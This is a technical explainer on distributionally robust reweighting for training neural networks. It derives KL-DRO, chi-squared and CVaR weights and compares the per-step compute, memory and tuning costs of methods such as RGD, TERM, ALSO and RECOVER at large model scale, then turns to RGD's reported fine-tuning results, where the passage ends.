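# Does distributionally robust reweighting scale to billion-parameter models without extra compute per step?

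## How robust optimisation turns losses into weights

Distributionally robust reweighting is a family of methods for training machine-learning models that weight each example according to how badly the model currently predicts it. Ordinary training weights every example equally. The methods come from distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), a branch of operations research and statistics that seeks decisions that still work when the data follow a somewhat different distribution from the expected one. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace DRO to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much a newsvendor should stock when only the mean and variance of demand are known. The variants used in machine learning, which consider all distributions close to the observed data, entered the field around 2013.

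*Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kumar, Majmundar and colleagues at Google, 2023) presented a version called re-weighted gradient descent (RGD). The researchers wrote that it runs as fast as standard training and "scales to models with billions of parameters". A method could easily need little extra compute to weight examples at that size and still fail to make a large model better on new data. Both the compute and the improvement depend on where the weights come from.

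### Losses, batches and gradient steps

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. For each training example, a loss measures how wrong the model's output is. The loss is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and larger for a worse one. In a language model, the loss on a word is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that word, so the loss is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 3.9 for a probability of one in fifty.

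Stochastic gradient descent trains a model in many small steps. Each step draws a minibatch, a random subset of the examples, and computes the loss on each example. It then computes the gradient of each loss, which is the direction of parameter change that raises that loss fastest, averages these gradients, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. Reweighting changes only the averaging. Kumar and Suggala (2023) explain in *Re-weighted gradient descent via distributionally robust optimization* that the update then uses a weighted average of the gradients, with more weight on the difficult examples.

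Training with plain averaging over the whole dataset minimises the average training loss. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The goal of lowering this loss is good generalisation, meaning good performance on data outside the training set.

Large models usually go through this process at least twice. Pretraining starts from random parameters and uses a very large, varied dataset, at great expense. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained parameters on a much smaller dataset, often for a single task.

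### The worst nearby distribution

DRO replaces the average loss with the largest average loss that any nearby distribution can produce, and minimises that instead:

min over θ, max over q, of Σ qᵢ ℓᵢ(θ), subject to D(q) ≤ ρ.

θ stands for the parameters and ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on example i. The list q holds N non-negative weights that sum to one, D(q) measures how far they are from equal weights of 1/N, and the radius ρ limits that distance. A radius of zero gives ERM. Since q only reweights examples already in the dataset, a "different distribution" means the same examples in different proportions. Proportions that favour high-loss examples raise the average loss most.

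KL-DRO measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(q) = Σ qᵢ log(N qᵢ). It is zero for equal weights and log N when one example has all the weight. With this choice the inner maximisation has an exact solution, which Kumar and colleagues derive with a Lagrange multiplier β, in effect a price per unit of divergence. One maximises

Σ qᵢ ℓᵢ − β [Σ qᵢ log(N qᵢ) − ρ].

At the maximum, shifting a sliver of weight from one example to another gains nothing. The derivative with respect to qᵢ, which is ℓᵢ − β log(N qᵢ) − β, must therefore be the same for every example. That holds only if log qᵢ equals ℓᵢ/β plus a constant, so qᵢ is proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/β). Substituting these weights back makes the individual losses cancel and leaves β log E[exp(ℓ/β)] + βρ, where E is the plain average over the dataset. With γ written for 1/β, the part that depends on the parameters is the KL-DRO dual:

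(1/γ) log E[exp(γ × loss)].

The search over all nearby distributions reduces to one average. The sharpness γ sets how strongly the weights respond to the loss.

A given radius ρ determines γ through a further minimisation over β, but in practice people usually pick γ and let it determine the radius. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, note that for a fixed γ the dual equals the maximum of the weighted loss minus 1/γ times the divergence. A fixed γ therefore penalises divergence rather than capping it as a fixed ρ does, and the implied radius changes during training with the spread of the losses.

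The weights appear when one differentiates the dual with respect to the parameters:

1. The derivative of a logarithm is one over its argument, so E[exp(γℓ)] moves into the denominator.
2. The derivative of exp(γℓᵢ) is γ exp(γℓᵢ) times the gradient of ℓᵢ.
3. The γ from the second step cancels the 1/γ in front, and the 1/N in numerator and denominator cancels too.

The gradient of the worst-case objective is Σ wᵢ ∇ℓᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(γℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(γℓⱼ), where ∇ℓᵢ is the ordinary gradient for example i. Minimising the worst case therefore amounts to ordinary gradient descent with exponential weights. For a given γ, the weights depend only on the differences between losses. If one loss exceeds another by d, its weight is exp(γd) times as large. The weights become equal as γ approaches zero and concentrate on the largest loss as γ grows without limit.

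### Four examples

With γ = 1, a batch of four examples with losses 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 4 has exponentials of 1.105, 1.649, 2.718 and 54.598, which sum to 60.07. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives weights of 1.8%, 2.7%, 4.5% and 90.9%. ERM would give each example 25%.

A common measure of this concentration is the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For weights that sum to one, this is 1/Σwᵢ². Here Σwᵢ² is 0.829 and the effective sample size is 1.2, down from 4, so the step depends on little more than one example. The measure comes from importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives it as the number of unweighted samples that would give an estimate with the same variance, assuming the quantity being averaged is unrelated to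 the weights. Loss-based weights break that assumption because examples with high losses often have large gradients too. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) reports a related objection from the statistician Art Owen, that the formula ignores the values being averaged. The effective sample size is therefore only a rough guide to how noisy a step will be.

Other distance measures weight the losses differently. The chi-squared divergence penalises the squared deviation of each weight from equality, which makes the weight linear in the loss. For positive losses, Kumar and colleagues give it as the loss plus a constant. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) uses a cap instead of a smooth penalty. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, by Levy, Carmon and colleagues, defines it so that no example may receive more than 1/(αN) of the weight,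 where α is a fraction between zero and one. The worst case then spreads the weight evenly over the fraction α of examples with the highest losses and gives the rest none.

| Weighting | Loss 0.1 | Loss 0.5 | Loss 1 | Loss 4 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 4.0 |
| KL-DRO, γ = 0.1 | 21.7% | 22.6% | 23.7% | 32.0% | 3.9 |
| Chi-squared, constant = 1 | 11.5% | 15.6% | 20.8% | 52.1% | 2.8 |
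| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2.0 |
| KL-DRO, γ = 1 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 4.5% | 90.9% | 1.2 |

Sharpness matters at least as much as the choice of divergence. At γ = 0.1 the exponential weights are milder than the chi-squared ones, but at γ = 1 a single example dominates. RGD caps the loss inside the exponential because the weights are this sensitive to one extreme loss.

### A small radius: a penalty on variance

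One argument for DRO concerns ordinary generalisation, where training and test data come from the same distribution. Standard results in learning theory bound a model's expected loss on new data by its average training loss, plus a term proportional to √(variance of the loss / n), where n is the number of training examples, plus smaller terms. ERM minimises only the average. Adding the variance term to the objective makes it harder to minimise, because the sum is generally non-convex (it may have many separate local minima) even when the loss itself is convex.

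Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, showed that DRO gets round this. They used the chi-squared divergence with a radius of ρ/n, which shrinks as the dataset grows, and found that the worst-case loss equals

average loss + √(2ρ × variance / n),

up to an error of order 1/n. The core of the proof is short. Write each weight as 1/n + uᵢ. The worst case then exceeds the average by the sum of uᵢ times the deviation of ℓᵢ from the mean. The radius caps the length of the vector u, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum is largest when u is proportional to the deviations; working out its value gives the square-root term. The formula is exact as long as no weight has to go negative, a condition that holds when the losses vary enough.

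Kuhn and colleagues extend the connection to a broad class of divergences that includes Kullback–Leibler. If γ is fixed instead of the radius, the penalty is on the variance itself, and for small γ the dual is approximately the average loss plus γ/2 times the variance. The four losses above have mean 1.4 and variance 2.355, so at γ = 0.1 the approximation gives 1.518, while the exact value is 1.524.

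The guarantee needs independent training examples from the same distribution as the test data, and a bounded loss. It also needs a convex loss to ensure that the optimiser finds the minimum. Neural networks do not have convex losses, and the negative logarithm of a probability has no upper bound. Li and colleagues prove that a small positive γ reduces the variance of the losses, but only for generalised linear models, a class that includes linear and logistic regression. Even where the assumptions hold, DRO does not always beat ERM. Duchi and Namkoong give an example in which DRO's excess error falls at log n / n and ERM's at 1/√n, but they also point to classical estimation problems, with a correctly specified model, in which DRO is somewhat less efficient.

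The penalty also shrinks as the dataset grows. With ρ = 1, it is a tenth of a standard deviation at 200 examples and a thousandth at two million. The constants in such bounds grow with the complexity of the model, so these figures are only a rough guide for a network with billions of parameters. Even so, the effect seems more likely to show up in fine-tuning on scarce data than in pretraining. The argument assumes a small radius, so it doesn't cover strong weights. At γ = 1, the weights in the four-example batch have a divergence of 0.99 from equal weights, out of a possible 1.39.

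### A large radius: protection for rare groups

The other argument concerns test data that differ from the training data, and it keeps the radius fixed however much data there is. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, start from the fact that if the test distribution lies within the radius, the expected loss on it cannot, by definition, exceed the worst-case loss that DRO minimises. For CVaR at level α, this worst-case loss is the expected loss on the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the data. Training needs no group labels, so the method can protect a minority that nobody has identified.

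Robust optimisation reduces average performance. In one simulation, Duchi and Namkoong trained linear classifiers on 100 examples and tested them on data from a gradually rotated version of the true rule. ERM had the lowest average loss without rotation, and the most robust model had the lowest under large rotations. In another simulation, a regression in which 5% of cases followed a different rule, greater robustness lowered the 90th percentile of the loss but slightly raised the mean.

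Reweighting cannot prepare a model for kinds of examples that are absent from the training distribution, and the guarantee covers only test distributions within the radius. For KL-DRO, the worst-case loss over the population is finite only if extreme losses are rare enough for the average of exp(γ × loss) to be finite at some positive γ. The radius is also hard to choose. Duchi and Namkoong call its exact relation to the size of the protected group "challenging" to establish, and offer heuristics for setting it.

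If the variance argument is right, mild weights should improve average test performance when data are scarce. The subgroup argument implies that strong weights should improve performance on the worst groups and may well lower the average. A higher average score on a standard benchmark therefore supports the variance argument but provides little evidence for or against the subgroup argument.

### Reversing the sign

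Both arguments assume that an example with a high loss is worth learning from, but its label may be wrong. *Constrained Instance and Class Reweighting for Robust Learning under Label Noise* (Kumar and Amid, 2021; this is Abhishek Kumar, not Ramnath Kumar of the RGD paper) addresses this possibility by replacing the maximum over nearby distributions with a minimum. The min–max problem becomes a min–min problem, and the same derivation gives weights proportional to exp(−loss/λ), where λ is a temperature. This is KL-DRO with a negative γ. For the four losses above, γ = −1 gives weights of 47.7%, 32.0%, 19.4% and 1.0%, with an effective sample size of 2.7. The 1.0% weight belongs to the example that had nine tenths of the weight under DRO.

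Kumar and Amid illustrate the effect on a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, 30% of them with flipped labels. By the twentieth pass through the data, a small network trained in the ordinary way had bent its decision boundary around the wrong labels. When they switched on low-loss weighting after the sixth pass, the boundary followed the crescents. Majidi, Amid and colleagues (2021) argue in *Exponentiated Gradient Reweighting for Robust Training Under Label Noise and Beyond* that even equal weights can lead to overfitting on noisy examples because their losses are larger, which would mean that DRO makes an existing problem worse.

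Both approaches are called robust, but DRO guards against a change in the population, while the min–min version guards against bad records. Kuhn and colleagues observe that optimising for the best nearby distribution recovers many estimators from classical robust statistics. The loss alone is not enough to choose between the two approaches, because a rare but correct example and a mislabelled one can have the same loss.

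Low-loss weighting also has uses unrelated to bad labels. In *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025) use it to stop a pretrained model from losing old abilities while it learns a new task. They choose weights that minimise the weighted loss plus a term that discourages concentration on a few examples, which gives exp(−loss/τ), where τ is a temperature. They describe the approach as "exactly the opposite of DRO in spirit". Their method, FLOW, also computes each weight only once, from the pretrained model's loss before fine-tuning begins, whereas DRO recomputes the weights from the current losses at every step.

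## What the weights cost in a training step

Recomputing every weight at every step adds little compute, even for a large model, because ordinary training already produces the losses that determine the weights. Nearly all the compute in a step goes into running text through the network and computing the gradient.

### One step at 7 billion parameters

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, it computes a probability for each next token, which gives the loss. In the backward pass, the training software works back through the layers to find the gradient. By a standard estimate, the forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter per token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes 4, because it computes derivatives both for the parameters and for the intermediate values. A 2,048-token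 text in a 7-billion-parameter model therefore costs about

6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 2,048 ≈ 8.6 × 10¹³ operations.

RGD adds about four operations to weight that text: it caps the loss, divides it by a constant, takes the exponential and multiplies the loss by the result. That is roughly one added operation for every twenty trillion.

The gradient of a weighted sum of losses is the weighted sum of their gradients, so the software can multiply each text's loss by its weight, add up the results and run a single backward pass on the total. Memory use barely changes because the software doesn't have to store a separate gradient for each text. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each of those gradients would take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

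### Holding the weight constant

The weight is a function of the loss, so automatic differentiation would normally differentiate it too. Kumar and colleagues' code for RGD prevents this with a stop-gradient, which treats the weight as a constant during the backward pass.

If gradients are allowed to flow through the weight, the product rule adds a second term. For an unclipped weight exp(γℓ), the gradient of weight times loss is exp(γℓ)(1 + γℓ) times the gradient of ℓ. The extra factor, 1 + γℓ, makes the weighting steeper than it should be under DRO. At γ = 1, this factor is 1.1 for a loss of 0.1 and 5 for a loss of 4.

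When the weights are normalised, differentiating through them can push the losses of some examples up instead of down. If m is the weighted average loss of the batch, differentiating Σ wᵢℓᵢ through the weights multiplies each wᵢ by 1 + γ(ℓᵢ − m). For a batch with losses 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 4 and γ = 1, m is 3.70 and the factor is negative for the three easier examples, so gradient descent would push their losses up. Differentiating the KL-DRO dual directly also avoids the problem, because its gradient already contains the right weights. The choice of method affects correctness but has almost no effect on compute.

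### What other algorithms add

Exact KL-DRO weights divide exp(γ × loss) by its average over the whole dataset. The parameters change at every step, so an exact average would require a fresh forward pass over all the data each time. Li and colleagues estimate it instead, in a method called TERM (tilted empirical risk minimisation). TERM stores one number, A, and updates it at each step:

A ← (1 − δ) × A + δ × (batch average of exp(γ × loss)).

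The rate δ, between zero and one, sets how quickly old batches fade from the moving average A, and each example's weight is exp(γ × loss)/A. The convergence proof uses two independent minibatches per step, one for the gradient and one for A. In experiments a single minibatch did about as well, so Li and colleagues used one, which takes less compute. ABSGD (attentional-biased stochastic gradient descent) keeps the same kind of moving average, and Kumar and colleagues treat it as identical to the stochastic form of TERM. Both methods use the same compute per step as ERM, but they add a setting to tune, and the average lags behind the model.

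Primal–dual methods store the distribution q itself, with one weight per training example. They draw examples according to q, update the parameters, and then raise the weights of examples with high losses. Kumar and colleagues list the compute per step as O(log n) times that of ordinary gradient descent for n examples, because a balanced tree lets these methods sample and update without processing all n weights. For a large network this overstates the compute, because the tree's operations add to the gradient computation rather than multiply it, and a tree over a billion examples has only about 30 levels.

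Kumar and colleagues also call storing the weights infeasible at the scale of large language models. A billion four-byte weights would take up 4 gigabytes, less than a third of what the model's own parameters need at two bytes each. Sow, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2025) raise a stronger objection in *Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining*. Pretraining usually shows the model each text only once, so a weight learned for one text has no later use.

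A more recent optimiser, ALSO (Adaptive Loss Scaling Optimizer), also stores weights, either for single examples or for groups such as classes and data sources. Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, describe a step as follows:

1. Scale the gradients in the batch by the stored weights.
2. Extrapolate by taking twice the current gradient minus the previous one, and pass the result to Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter.
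3. Multiply each stored weight by an exponential of its latest loss, extrapolated in the same way, pull the weights back towards a starting distribution, and rescale them to sum to one.

The third operation takes time proportional to the number of weights. Feoktistov and colleagues timed it on ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, using batches of 64, datasets of up to a million examples and one consumer graphics card. Averaged over 25 steps, the weight update took less time than the parameter update at every dataset size, and the parameter update took less time than the gradient. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the gradient would take hundreds of times more compute and the weight update the same amount, so the weight update should take a smaller share of each step. The extrapolation does need more memory, because it keeps the previous gradient, which takes another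 14 gigabytes spread over the devices.

Some DRO methods need far more memory. Feoktistov and colleagues point to those based on SAGA, an algorithm that reduces noise by storing a gradient for every example. With a million examples and 7 billion parameters, it would have to store 7 × 10¹⁵ numbers.

RECOVER, the method in *An Online Method for A Class of Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020), requires more arithmetic. It trains in stages, each with a constant step size, and keeps running estimates of the average exponential loss and its gradient. It updates these estimates by evaluating the same batch at both the old and the new parameters. Kumar and colleagues count two backward passes and estimate that each step takes twice as much computation as in ordinary training.

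Feoktistov and colleagues add that RECOVER's exponentials can overflow when the temperature is low. An untrained language model with a 32,000-token vocabulary has a loss of about 10.4, so at a temperature of 0.1 the exponential is about e¹⁰⁴, which is beyond the range of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Code for normalised weights avoids this by subtracting the largest loss first, and RGD avoids it by clipping. Feoktistov and colleagues also object to using the fully adversarial weights from the start, because high losses early in training may only mean that the model has not yet learned much. For this reason, ALSO changes its weights gradually.

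For comparison, two approaches from outside DRO need more than one backward pass per training step. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for parameters whose loss stays low when they change slightly. It first moves the parameters in the direction that raises the loss and then computes the gradient there, which takes two full forward and backward passes. Meta-learning methods choose weights that improve performance on a small trusted dataset. A typical version makes a trial update, measures the loss on the trusted data, differentiates that loss through the trial update to obtain the weights, and then makes the real update. This takes at least three backward passes.

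Other methods score texts with a reference model. A reference model the same size as the model being trained adds a forward pass to each step, which increases compute by a third. A reference model with 1 billion parameters adds about 5% when the model being trained has 7 billion. Scoring all the texts once before training, as FLOW does, takes a third of the compute of one epoch (one pass of training over the dataset), or a ninth of the compute of a three-epoch run. DoReMi, which weights whole sources of pretraining data, first trains small proxy models.

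| Method | Extra work per step | Arithmetic per step (ERM = 1) | Main extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGD | A few operations per text | 1 | None |
| TERM, ABSGD | A few operations per text | 1 | One running average |
| Primal–dual | Tree sampling and update | About 1 | One weight per example |
| ALSO | Update of all stored weights | About 1 | Weights and previous gradient |
| Same-size reference model | One forward pass | 1.33 | Second set of parameters |
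| RECOVER | Second evaluation of the batch | 2 | Old parameters and gradient estimate |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | Second forward and backward pass | 2 | Parameter perturbation |
| Meta-learned weights | At least two more backward passes | About 3 or more | Trial parameters |

### Weights that depend on the whole batch

Operation counts leave out coordination between processors. Large-scale training splits each batch across many processors, and a normalised weight depends on the losses from all of them.

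In the code of Sow and colleagues, processors exchange losses once, between the forward and backward passes. Each processor computes the losses of its own texts and sends them to all the others. Every processor then computes the full set of weights and keeps the ones for its own texts. It multiplies its weighted loss by the number of processors, to cancel the training framework's averaging of gradients, and starts its backward pass.

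The processors exchange only the losses, which take up very little space. Sow and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with 128 texts per step, so the losses occupy about half a kilobyte at four bytes each, whereas one copy of the gradient occupies 14 gigabytes. With texts of up to 8,192 tokens, a step takes about 4.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, which would take 1.7 seconds on 64 processors each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second. Exchanging half a kilobyte normally takes less than a millisecond, although every processor must also wait for the slowest one to finish its forward pass. Sow and colleagues call their overhead "nearly zero" because the method needs no extra loss or gradient computations. The estimate here agrees, but neither it nor their claim is based on measured step times.

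Gradient accumulation makes normalised weights harder to compute. When a batch does not fit in memory, each processor processes it in smaller pieces called microbatches. It runs the forward and backward passes for one microbatch, adds the gradient to a running total and discards the intermediate values before starting the next. But a normalised weight for the first microbatch depends on losses from the whole batch, which are not all available until the last microbatch has gone through the network.

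Pipeline parallelism raises the same difficulty. It places different layers on different devices, and common schedules start the backward pass of early microbatches while later ones are still in the forward pass. Waiting for every loss before starting the backward pass would leave devices idle and make them store more intermediate values. An extra forward pass to collect the losses would add a third to the arithmetic. Normalising the weights within each microbatch avoids the wait but changes the method, and with one text per microbatch every weight equals one.

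For plain KL-DRO weights there is a cheaper solution, because the normaliser is the same for every text:

Σ wᵢ ∇ℓᵢ = [Σ exp(γℓᵢ) ∇ℓᵢ] / [Σ exp(γℓᵢ)].

Each device can accumulate the top and bottom sums separately and divide once, just before the parameter update. Subtracting the same constant from every loss keeps the exponentials in range and cancels in the division. The method of Sow and colleagues doesn't allow the sums to be accumulated this way, because it rescales the losses by the smallest and largest in the batch before it caps and exponentiates them. RGD doesn't need separate sums, since it leaves out the normaliser and each weight depends only on its own text. Unnormalised weights change the overall size of the gradient, however, and Kumar and colleagues advise retuning the learning rate (the size of each parameter step), generally downwards.

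SCDRO, a method for KL-DRO with a fixed radius, learns the temperature together with the model. Kumar and colleagues wanted to compare it with RGD on an image classifier but could not get it to work in JAX, Google's numerical computing library. They attributed this mainly to the difficulty of synchronising parameter values across devices. The model had only about 22 million parameters, so the obstacle was engineering effort, not the amount of arithmetic.

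### Access to individual losses

Reweighting also requires the training software to output a loss for each text. The reference code of Sow and colleagues computes a loss for every token from the model's full table of output scores, then averages these losses within each text, ignoring padding. The table holds a score for every vocabulary token at every position in the text. With 2,048 positions, a vocabulary of 128,000 and four bytes per score, it takes up about a gigabyte per text.

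Many large training runs avoid storing the full set of output scores. Fused loss kernels, such as those in Liger Kernel and Cut Cross-Entropy, combine the last layer with the loss calculation and process the scores in blocks. Reweighting works well with kernels that return a loss for every token, because the software can average the losses for each text and then apply the weights. If a kernel returns only the batch average, the per-text losses needed for reweighting are unavailable.

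Some fused kernels save work by computing the last layer's gradient during the forward pass, before any weight exists. These kernels add together the contributions of different texts, so scaling the result afterwards works only if every text in the call has the same weight. Calling the kernel separately for each text solves this but is somewhat less efficient. Reweighting may therefore mean giving up an existing optimisation, in which case the fair comparison is with ordinary training that uses it.

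### Bias from small batches

Normalising within a batch also changes, on average, what the model learns. In ordinary training, the average gradient over many random batches equals the gradient over the full dataset. Levy and colleagues show that this does not hold for DRO, because the worst-case weights are computed separately for each batch, using only the examples in it. The average worst-case loss over batches is never higher than the worst-case loss over the full dataset and is usually lower.

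Suppose one text in a hundred has a loss of 4 and the rest have a loss of 0.1. For CVaR with α = 0.01, the true worst-case loss is 4. A batch of four texts usually contains no hard text, so its worst-case loss averages only 0.25. With 128 texts, the average rises to about 2.6. At a batch size of one, every normalised weight is one, so the method is the same as ERM.

Levy and colleagues prove that for CVaR the gap is at most the largest possible loss divided by √(αn), where n is now the batch size. With α = 0.5 and a batch of 128, that is an eighth of the largest loss. For a chi-squared penalty with a fixed strength, the bound shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n. They trained linear classifiers on digits and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that the bias had a negligible effect at batches as small as 10. They also built an estimator that removes the bias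 by combining batches of different sizes, but its extra noise made it worse in practice than a well-tuned minibatch. The bias therefore seems unimportant for mild weights, but the example above suggests that it could matter when protecting a very rare group.

Unnormalised exponential weights avoid this bias. They come from minimising the average of exp(γ × loss) instead of the logarithm of that average, and both objectives have their minimum at the same parameters. Since the first is a plain average, its minibatch gradient is correct on average at any batch size.

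### From one step to a whole run

A method that adds no compute per step can still need more steps. Li and colleagues report that TERM took up to two or three times as long as ERM in wall-clock time across their case studies, although each iteration had the same complexity. Their theory suggests that this is partly because a larger positive γ makes the objective more sharply curved, so the optimiser has to take smaller steps. For full-batch training under fairly strong conditions, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to γ once γ is large. The worst-case bound for the minibatch version grows exponentially with γ, though Li and colleagues found that moderate values of γ did much better than this in practice. These problems were small by current standards, so training a language model may also take longer, but not necessarily by a factor of two to three.

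Tuning can take more compute than any of this. For RGD, Kumar and colleagues generally searched five clipping levels and a range of learning rates. For ABSGD, they list four values of the exponential scale, three of the moving-average rate and seven learning rates, for 84 possible combinations. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 175 billion tokens, as Sow and colleagues did, takes about 7 × 10²¹ operations. Trying five clipping levels at that size would take five times as many, however little compute the weights need.

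In practice people tune on smaller models and hope the settings carry over. The settings listed by Sow and colleagues give some reason for doubt, because the temperature rises with model size, from 0.4 for their models of up to 300 million parameters to 1 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 2 for the 7-billion-parameter one. Kumar and colleagues ran some experiments with the clipping level fixed at 1, which would remove most of the compute needed for tuning if that value worked equally well at larger sizes.

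Uneven weights also make a step less efficient, because the model still processes examples whose weights are close to zero. In the four-example batch with γ = 1, the effective sample size is 1.2. By that rough measure, a step would need more than three times as many examples to average out as much noise as an equally weighted batch of four. If some weights are exactly zero, the software could skip the backward pass for those examples. With CVaR at α = 0.5, half the batch would need only a forward pass, which would cut the arithmetic by a third.

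Sow and colleagues saw signs of such waste in a small language model, where lowering the temperature to 0.2 hurt performance. They attribute this to filtering out too many low-loss texts. In their 7-billion-parameter run, the largest weight in a batch of 128 was typically around 0.01, compared with 0.0078 for equal weighting. If no weight exceeds 0.01, the effective sample size is at least 100. Weights this close to equal waste little of the batch, but they also leave the gradient close to that of ordinary training.

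## A 2023 claim: clipped exponential weights

Kumar and colleagues designed RGD to keep its weights close to equal. They cap each loss before exponentiating it, so the hardest example in a batch never weighs much more than the easiest. RGD therefore differs only slightly from ERM, and the paper's gains of up to two points on a standard language benchmark need an explanation.

### The algorithm

One step of RGD goes as follows:

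1. Draw a minibatch of B examples, each with the same probability.
2. Run the forward pass and record the loss ℓᵢ of each example.
3. Replace any loss above the clipping level τ by τ itself.
4. Compute the weight wᵢ = exp(min(ℓᵢ, τ)/(τ + 1)) and hold it constant during the backward pass.
5. Add up wᵢ∇ℓᵢ over the batch and divide by B, not by the sum of the weights.
6. Pass the result to the optimiser, which can be plain gradient descent or Adam.

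The sharpness γ is always 1/(τ + 1), so τ is the only new setting. An example with a loss of zero has a weight of 1, and an example with a loss of τ or more has a weight of exp(τ/(τ + 1)). That exponent is below one, so no weight can be more than e (about 2.72) times another. The table gives the limits for the five clipping levels that Kumar and colleagues searched.

| Clipping level τ | Sharpness γ | Largest ratio of two weights | Lowest possible effective sample size |
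|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.65 | 94% of the batch |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.12 | 87% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 2.30 | 84% |
| 7 | 0.125 | 2.40 | 83% |
| 9 | 0.10 | 2.46 | 82% |

If the largest ratio is R, the effective sample size is at least 4R/(R + 1)² times the batch size. It reaches this minimum when one example in R + 1 has the full weight and all the others have zero loss. A batch of 128 at τ = 1 is therefore worth at least 120 equally weighted examples.

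For the four losses 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 4, clipping at τ = 1 gives weights of 1.05, 1.28, 1.65 and 1.65. These are 18.7%, 22.8%, 29.3% and 29.3% of the total, and the effective sample size is 3.9. Unclipped KL-DRO with γ = 1 gave the hardest example 90.9%. At τ = 9 none of the four losses reaches the clipping level, and the shares equal those of KL-DRO with γ = 0.1, where the hardest example gets 32.0%.

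A loss of 1 means that the model gives the correct answer a probability of 37%. At τ = 1, RGD therefore gives the same weight to an example where this probability is 36% and one where it is close to zero. If every loss in a batch is above τ, all the weights are equal and the gradient is ERM's gradient multiplied by 1.65. This case matters for several of the experiments.

### What the clipped weights minimise

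Kumar and colleagues prove convergence for the version without clipping. They assume that the loss is convex in the parameters and continuously differentiable, that the loss and its gradient are bounded, and that the parameters stay within a convex, closed and bounded set. If the step sizes shrink in proportion to 1/√t, then after T steps the expected value of the KL-DRO dual exceeds its minimum by at most a constant times log T/√T. The factor log T/√T falls from 0.092 at ten thousand steps to 0.014 at a million.

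The proof is short. The exponential function is convex and increasing, so exp(γℓ) is convex whenever ℓ is, and so is its average over the dataset. A 2013 theorem by Shamir and Zhang then bounds how far gradient descent can be from the minimum of that average. Because the loss is bounded, the average can't come close to zero, so taking its logarithm changes the gap by at most a constant factor.

Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the result doesn't apply to any of the deep networks in the paper. It also covers only how well training minimises the objective, not how well the model does on new data.

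Clipping changes the objective itself. Integrating the clipped weight with respect to the loss shows what the algorithm minimises, namely the plain average of

G(ℓ) = (exp(γℓ) − 1)/γ for ℓ ≤ τ, and G(τ) + exp(γτ)(ℓ − τ) for ℓ > τ.

G grows exponentially up to the clipping level and linearly above it. It is convex and increasing, so the same proof would work for convex losses, but the algorithm would converge to the minimum of the average of G instead of the minimum of the KL-DRO dual. Clipped RGD is in effect ERM with a modified loss. The robust objective motivates the weights, but its guarantee about the worst nearby distribution doesn't carry over unchanged once many losses exceed τ.

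### Fine-tuning and changed test data

The paper's models range from about half a million to about 120 million parameters. Scores in the table are percentages, and higher is better, except for log-perplexity, which is the average loss per token.

| Model and test | Parameters | ERM | RGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, fine-tuned on GLUE | 110 million | 80.11 | 82.05 |
| EfficientNetV2-L, fine-tuned on Cars | 120 million | 92.03 | 92.62 |
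| EfficientNetV2-L, fine-tuned on Food101 | 120 million | 92.65 | 92.75 |
| ResNet-50 with FRR, DomainBed | 25 million | 69.90 | 70.60 |
| ResNet-32, long-tailed CIFAR-10 | 0.5 million | 78.78 | 81.33 |
| ViT-S, ImageNet from scratch | 22 million | 78.44 | 79.11 |
| DeiT-S, ImageNet from scratch | 22 million | 80.05 | 80.13 |
| BERT-base, pretraining | 110 million | 71.31 | 71.35 |
| 6-layer language model, log-perplexity | Tens of millions | 2.922 | 2.898 |

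The GLUE result is the strongest evidence for RGD on language. GLUE is a collection of tests of language understanding, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Kumar and colleagues used seven of its tasks to test RGD on BERT, a 2018 Google language model that is fine-tuned separately for each task. Scores rose by 1.7 points on MNLI, 1.4 on QQP, 2.4 on QNLI, 1.2 on SST-2 and 4.0 on CoLA, but fell on MRPC. Judging from the averages, the remaining task, RTE, rose by about three points or more. Kumar and Suggala report a standard deviation of 0.42 points for the average gain and call the gain statistically significant.

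If the variance argument for DRO is right, gains should be larger on smaller training sets, and the results only partly fit. CoLA and RTE, with about 8,600 and 2,500 training examples, improved most. But MRPC, with about 3,700, got worse, and MNLI improved by 1.7 points even though it has nearly 400,000. RTE is also a noisy test. Its development set, the labelled examples kept back for checking a model, has only 277 items, so each answer changes the score by 0.36 points.

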